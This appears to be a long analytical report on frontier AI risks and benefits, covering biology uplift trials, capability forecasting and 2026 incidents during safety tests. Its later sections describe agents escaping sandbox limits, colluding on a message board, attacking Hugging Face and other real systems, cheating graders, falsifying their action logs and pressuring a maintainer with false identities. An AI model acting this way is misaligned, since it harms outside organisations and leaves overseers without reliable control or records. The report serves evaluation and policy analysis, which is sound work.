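The trial rules out the large effect that many experts expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 27% of people with models, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks. Four did, which is far too few for chance to explain the gap. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median prediction of 40%.

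The trial can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one complete project, so the trial probably overstates what novices could do alone. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get more practice with the models than the four hours of training participants received.

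Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found a fivefold uplift. So they treated laboratory skill as one of several causes of the risk.

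No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. A co-author of the earlier trial wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He suggested running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests predict anything. If a trial found a danger, the developer could still tighten the model's safeguards, unless it was open-weight.

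### Written tests point the other way

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, is meant to measure practical know-how that textbooks leave out. Its questions are about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Leading virologists who took parts of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

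A high score on this test shows that a model can give good written advice about an experiment somebody else has already done and described. It doesn't show that the model is a better virologist than the experts. SecureBio chose questions that would stump experts, so their score of 22% doesn't mean that they usually fail in their own laboratories. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge that leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

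*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested people instead of models alone. Novices worked at a computer on eight sets of problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is about equal to the high end of the laboratory trial's. The two studies measured different things, but both compared novices with and without AI, and their results suggest that models help far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

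The novices still didn't use the models to their full ability. With AI help they scored 28% on the virology test, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Safeguards did little to stop the novices, and nearly 90% said they had little trouble getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

Developers have run similar studies on planning. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave half of them GPT-4, and found only small improvements that could have been chance. By 2026, biologists with doctorates in Anthropic's study of virology protocols scored 0.64 on average with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. The tasks differed, so the two results don't measure a trend precisely, but they fit the rise in written scores.

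In July 2025, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its safety framework. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The precaution was reasonable because written tests could no longer show that models were safe, and no large laboratory trial had reported results. When one later did, its results suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared, at least for novices using that summer's models.

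### Why paper and laboratory disagree

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through repeated practice. A novice has to learn how to keep cells free of contamination and recognise when they look unhealthy, which is hard to convey in a written answer. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), found another cause in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Before the hands-on part of the DNA task, participants had to make a plan, which needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones, often on a model's advice. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.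 Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the success rate implied by the original count. Poor lab technique can therefore explain fewer of the other 44 failures than that count suggested.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. But it might not, because better advice would only get more people as far as the practical steps, and nobody knows how many would complete them. The reanalysis is a good reason to run another trial, which is still needed to measure the uplift.

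Written tests also use questions in which an expert has supplied the right terms and relevant facts, whereas a novice may not know which facts matter or notice that an answer is wrong. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

### Novices and experts

Experts may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and reject bad answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) supports this. It reports that, in tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 offered overly optimistic plans and made up some figures. People who knew how to challenge the model caught the errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

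A defensive exercise suggests that the gap with specialists is narrowing for people who already have some training. Anthropic gave five biologists with doctorates 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease, each working with someone skilled at using AI. The two teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. This is weak evidence because there were only five teams, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

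The biggest increase in danger may therefore come from skilled people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. However, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that even well-funded terrorists with real expertise have not managed to build true weapons of mass destruction. It cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited scientists and had plenty of money, but whose 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people at the time. No published trial has measured what models add to experts' work in a laboratory. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

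### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic's safety framework defines two levels of dangerous chemical and biological capability, based on whom a model could help. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon with that potential.

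In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's test summary, the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July and also treats the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1.

The CB-1 finding is partly a precaution. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively" treated its models as passing. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, far above the experts' average, and did well on two long planning tasks. But these tests were done on computers, and the 2025 trial showed that such results can poorly predict what a beginner does in the lab. It is safer to read CB-1 as meaning that Anthropic can't rule out that a science graduate with Claude could build a weapon than as proof that one could.

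The CB-2 finding relies more on expert judgement. Anthropic asked specialists to work with the model on possible attacks and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model has few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and that it tends to make mistakes that only an expert would notice.

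A model could fall short of CB-2 because it can't replace the best experts, yet still make a team of experts much faster. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that its judgement on CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic also changed the definition this year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record, the old version was about help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, and Anthropic itself decides whether its models meet it.

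### Narrow models

In an experiment published in 2022, a drug-discovery system proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. The system was not a language model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, normally set it to avoid toxicity, but the company's scientists reversed that setting for a conference on weapons control. The results included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the system predicted would be even more toxic. The scientists did not make any of the proposed molecules.

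The experiment shows how little separates a useful design tool from a dangerous one, but it shows less about marginal risk. A predicted molecule may turn out to be harmless or impossible to make, and the known weapons were already in the scientific literature. Anyone who wanted to make anything on the list would still have needed chemists, ingredients and a laboratory.

Narrow models, which most definitions of frontier AI leave out, have since become more capable. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 had designed working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) reports that the scientists made nearly 300 of the designs and that 16 worked.

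In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses? …Not really* (2026), the blogger eukaryote disputes how new these viruses are, comparing the work to a language model that has studied many copies of one famous poem, is given its opening line and produces something close to the original. The objection is fair if "designed" means invented from nothing. But a variation on a known virus can behave differently, and some of the new phages killed *E. coli* better than natural ones. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data, which is one safeguard that can be built into a narrow system with little effect on its other uses.

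General models may also make narrow ones easier to use. Today a person needs some expertise to give a protein-design tool the right input and understand the output. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects agents to run such tools for people and explain the results in ordinary language. If he is right, a rule that covers only general models would leave out the tools, and testing a general model without them would underestimate what its users can do.

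### Telling a scientist from an attacker

The people models can help most with a biological weapon look much like legitimate researchers, and some of them are. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had banned working scientists in five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. One was writing a grant proposal for experiments to make a virus spread more easily, apparently for a military research body, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The scientists had hidden the purpose of their work, but Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

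Blocking whole subjects avoids guessing at users' intentions, but it stops a lot of harmless research. In August, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's blocking of biology requests by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. Vaccine and drug developers also need those subjects.

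Safeguards like these don't work on open-weight models. In a 2026 "pre-mortem", researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center imagined that an AI-enabled terrorist attack had met the casualty or damage threshold in California's law, then worked out how it could have happened. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the pre-mortem, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the attacker would probably use an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. He says that removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that open models stay about six months behind closed ones.

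Casper believes such an attack will happen eventually, and that there are credible risks within a year or two, if not already, because harmful abilities have always spread in the end. That history is good evidence that attackers will be able to get the models, but not that they will succeed with them. He is more confident about cyberattacks than about biology, where he says there has been less open research and no major incident. A pre-mortem also assumes the disaster happens, so it is better at finding weak points than at estimating how likely an attack is.

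### The same knowledge in defence

Vaccine designers use much of the same knowledge. In June 2026, an experimental vaccine that University of Cambridge scientists had designed with AI passed its first human trial. It appeared safe and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses, according to *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026). Only larger, longer studies can show whether the vaccine prevents disease.

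General models have helped with earlier stages. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents that chose design tools, wrote the code to connect them and proposed 92 nanobodies, small proteins that might block the Covid virus. The design work took a few days instead of weeks or months. When human scientists tested the nanobodies, two attached well to both the original virus and newer variants. The scientists also had to decide which of the agents' suggestions were practical in their laboratory. Defenders, like attackers, still need people to do the laboratory work, but defenders can work openly, hire experts and buy what they need.

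Detection can give defenders more time. SecureBio, for example, looks for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater, which could reveal a new pathogen before doctors notice unusual illness. The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

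Checking orders for synthetic DNA may be the cheapest protection. A supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and asks the customer about any match, which can stop an attacker whether or not a model helped them. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 could design sequences that got past some of the checks, but it rarely produced ones that met all the test's criteria, and Anthropic doubts that one can infer much about real viruses from the score. The larger weakness is that checking was still voluntary in the United States in early 2026. President Trump had replaced a Biden-era rule for federally funded research with a plan for a broader one, but the deadline passed without a new rule. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

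## Can dangerous abilities and behaviour be foreseen?

Anderljung and colleagues wanted special rules for frontier models partly because new abilities can appear without warning. If developers could forecast dangerous abilities, they could have safeguards ready in time, and regulators could leave most models alone. After events in 2026, people also worried that models would do harmful things nobody had asked for. Such behaviour is harder to forecast than abilities are, because a model may be able to do something for months before it does it.

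### Steady averages and sudden skills

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Nobody could have predicted these skills by extrapolating from the smaller models, whose results were flat.

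This can happen while overall performance improves steadily. Imagine a test of 100 skills, where models gain each skill suddenly but at a different model size. As models grow, the average score climbs about one point at a time, so a developer can predict that the next model will have 60 of the skills, but not which 60 or whether they include a dangerous one.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring method. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, scores that give credit only for a completely correct answer can jump, while the probability the model gives to each correct token rises smoothly. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that each succeeds independently with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is:

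p¹⁰

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

In a task with many steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.5 to 0.7 hardly changes the chance of completing the task, but an equal increase from 0.7 to 0.9 changes it so much that it looks like a breakthrough. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that this jump appears when researchers have only a few widely spaced results. Frontier developers release only a few models a year, so their results are usually widely spaced.

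Schaeffer's reply explains many jumps in ability, but those jumps can still be dangerous. An attacker needs the whole attack to work, so the danger to the victim depends on the chance of completing every step. The reply does suggest that testers could get some warning by scoring each step separately. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average before any model had finished the whole attack. A tester who counted only complete attacks would have seen no progress until a model finished one.

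Smooth scores can mislead as well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, one of the measures that made the jumps disappear. For each possible answer, it takes the gap between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up. Lower is better. Take two models that ignore the question and always give the same probabilities. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that is always certain of option A scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores:

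0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The score has halved, but neither model can answer any questions. The paper argues that some abilities still emerge suddenly on continuous measures that do reflect the skill. The scoring method therefore explains some of the jumps, but probably not all.

### Predicting a particular skill

More recent work suggests that jumps are only part of the difficulty. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, fell, rose and fell, fluctuated or showed no trend as models grew. The earlier study tested much smaller models, so the 39% may not apply to frontier models.

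Forecasting was still unreliable in early 2026, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). One reason is that training after pre-training often brings out abilities the model already had in some form. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that models trained with similar amounts of compute can therefore perform very differently. Developers can predict specific skills better when they change only the scale, but real models also differ in data and training methods.

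Experts' forecasts have been both too high and too low. In the 2025 biology trial, they greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the laboratory work with AI's help. AISI, by contrast, underestimated how well models would do against Zero Energy, a simulated company network it spent five months building. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

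AISI had tried to make this test harder than its earlier ones. It had planted no route for the attacker to find, and the network's computers had automatic protection. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, at a cost of $168. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was still easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's defences, no people were watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position. AISI presumably allowed for the deliberate conditions in its forecast, but the configuration mistake may explain part of the forecast's error.

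These two cases show that people who know a test well can be badly wrong about it only months ahead, though they don't establish how good experts are at forecasting in general. AISI was more cautious about open-weight models, writing that its data up to February could not show whether they would repeat the "more recent jumps" by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Tests with several levels of difficulty give more warning than a single pass or fail. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, runs one in which models attack real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any at the "elite" level. These results show a developer that the models' skill is rising, but not whether the next model will solve an elite challenge or still be far from doing so.

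### What people can add after release

A test before release shows what a model can do with the tools, instructions and budget that the testers gave it. AISI's Zero Energy results are a minimum. AISI said that a better scaffold, more spending or a person guiding the agent could all improve on them, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The ten-step task shows how much a tool can add without any change to the model. Suppose that the model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, and that somebody adds a program that detects a failed step and lets the model try once more. The chance of success at each step becomes:

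1 − 0.3² = 0.91

The chance of completing all ten steps rises from about 3% to 39%. Real second attempts often fail for the same reason as the first, so the gain would usually be smaller.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements from tools, better prompts, scaffolds and similar methods, and estimated how much more training compute would have raised benchmark scores by the same amount. Most methods were equivalent to using more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than twenty times. These estimates predate today's agents and don't apply to every task. Still, the gains are large enough that a developer or regulator who finds a model just below a dangerous level should assume somebody will later make it more capable.

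### The attack on Hugging Face

Forecasts of a model's abilities don't show whether it will misbehave without being told to. Official tests found little sign of such behaviour until late 2025. In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case.

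In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It used weaker safeguards than in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents got around both limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

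OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents later gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

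The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. None of this improved the agents' scores. Some agents continued after noting in their reasoning that they were probably acting without authorisation.

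OpenAI had enough evidence to expect more attempts by its agents to get around its limits, though nobody could have predicted the particular target. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, and later that month one of the company's teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access. Complex forms of cheating had also become more common during training, which had rewarded them. But the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board or how much agents were using it.

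Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and used what they call "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse most of about 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential details from the report. Their broad account is probably reliable because they had the messages written by the agents under investigation, but the finer counts are estimates.

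### Two other sets of tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests.

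In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems and exposed a security company's credentials. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything.

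The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped by itself, but only after breaking into a company's application. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but says three separate incidents can't establish it.

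AISI had its own incident in the same month, during tests in which it had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases people's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

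The behaviour depended heavily on the model. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unauthorised action, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These rates may be unreliable because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

### Early loss of control, or bad testing?

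OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". On this view, agents can already get around technical limits, work together and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered, and stronger models will be harder to stop. AISI wrote that it had never before seen such clear autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting.

On the other reading, the people running the tests made avoidable mistakes. They gave hacking tasks, some of them impossible, to models with weakened safeguards, and didn't watch the tests closely enough. Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). OpenAI likewise pointed out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The mistakes were real, though both companies have an interest in explanations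 that put less blame on their models.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* notes that this is harder to believe of AISI, a government body. AISI has no model to sell, and the incident exposed weaknesses in its own procedures.

Mistakes in the tests explain much of the misbehaviour, because they gave models the opportunity, but they don't explain why only some models took it in much the same tests. AISI also found that some agents went outside their limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Companies will make similar mistakes when they use agents for ordinary work, so it matters which models exploit them.

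The incidents don't amount to a full loss of control, in which people can't readily stop the systems. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude had pursued a goal of its own. But OpenAI found that some of its agents had set aside their assigned tasks to collect access and credentials for the group. That is closer to the behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, although it began as a way to pass a test.

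OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eleven days after agents had regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Some agents had also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked contained small falsifications. If later models falsify records better, mistakes in testing will become more dangerous because the people in charge will have less reliable records.

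### How much can a safety test reveal?

After the July incidents, AISI built simulations to see whether GPT-6 Astra would behave the same way. The model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated outside targets in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The tests put no real system at risk, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block such attacks.

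Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. Vague instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because Astra still occasionally attacked targets that were out of scope after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the scope clearly.

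OpenAI's own test had produced the opposite ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise AISI's findings. Both results may be correct, because a model can learn to respect limits in one kind of test and still exceed them in another. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to note that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

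Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour in a test is also harder to interpret, since a model might attack a target only because it believes nothing there is real. AISI considers this the main limitation of its simulations, although it thinks Astra could attempt the same behaviour outside them. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could still be dangerous, as Mythos 5 mistook real systems for a simulation.

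Rare behaviour is difficult to catch even if a model never suspects a test. The six runs that Anthropic found among 141,006 are about one in 23,500. If a model misbehaved independently at that rate, the chance of seeing at least one case in n runs would be:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)ⁿ

A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of catching the behaviour. Testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a million runs in ordinary use would contain about 43 cases. The true rate depends on the model's tools and instructions, so it could be much lower or higher in ordinary use.

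Testers are more likely to find dangerous behaviour if they concentrate on situations like those that have already caused trouble. AISI did this with Astra and thinks it could do much more. But the method works best on failures that people have already seen, and AISI calls finding new ones an "urgent and open technical question". Developers therefore also have to watch what models do after testing. AISI found its July incident because its security staff noticed unusual internet traffic. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident, and says real-time monitoring would have helped.

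## How large are the benefits, and do they need frontier models?

Neither Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in five to ten years nor a model's correct answers on a medical test shows that patients recover sooner. Researchers have to measure that in actual use, just as the biology trial measured what written tests could not. Benefits, like harms, should be judged by uplift, but the comparison for benefits should include older models as well as a search engine.

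### Mathematics

The best evidence that frontier models can do something new comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problems the model is bad at.

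The most admired result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that these zeros all have a real part of 1/2. The model's 199-page proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new bound means that the usual estimate of how many primes there are below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

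The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that if a person had produced this proof, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, and an outsider has repeated the check. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for it, because the algorithms it would improve are already fast. If the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Zvi reported in November holds up, it has already superseded this one.

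Most of the other results are less certain. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day of release over a sign error. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected fourteen others.

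Other parts of the release could fail in the same way. One manuscript claims to settle a famous question by proving that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. But the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody has confirmed them.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in code, but a person still has to check that this statement is the original problem. Lean also doesn't check that the code matches the argument in an accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two differ in OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

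Mathematicians will also need time to understand the results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the release as a set of "confirmed" breakthroughs and credits the confirmation to an independent advisory group. International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed the findings, which is more plausible given how many remain unchecked.

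Even if only the results with a Lean proof hold up, roughly 150 advances on open problems in one day would be an extraordinary contribution to mathematics, though no benefit to anyone else has been measured yet. OpenAI later claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, but this is still only a promise because the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

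### An enzyme and a drug

Results in biology are harder to check, because no program can confirm that a molecule does what a model predicts. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in viruses. Amodei suggested it might be a new way to edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20, and one agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of them. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

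Nobody knows what the system does, and no journal has reviewed the work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing. They had shared their findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and knew of no earlier published work.

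Outsiders can't settle that dispute without access to the training data. But if Mestre's group had already found the system, then even on Anthropic's account the benefit was an earlier announcement, because the world would have learned about the enzyme when the Danish team published. The 21-hour search is still impressive, and a fast search is useful when a database holds billions of sequences, but that is a much smaller benefit than a gene editor.

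Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is better documented. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI software to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, doctors gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest single dose could breathe out 98 ml more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20 ml.

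The 95% intervals for those two figures overlap (11 to 186 ml, and −116 to 76 ml), and the trial mainly tested safety, so the drug still needs a larger test. The trial also didn't show that chemists needed AI to find the drug. It did show that a molecule designed with AI can reach patients and look promising, and no drug from a general model had clearly got that far by then.

### Medicine

The largest trial of AI in medicine also tested a narrow system. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women having a mammogram to either the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or screening with AI. The AI software scored each image for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings.

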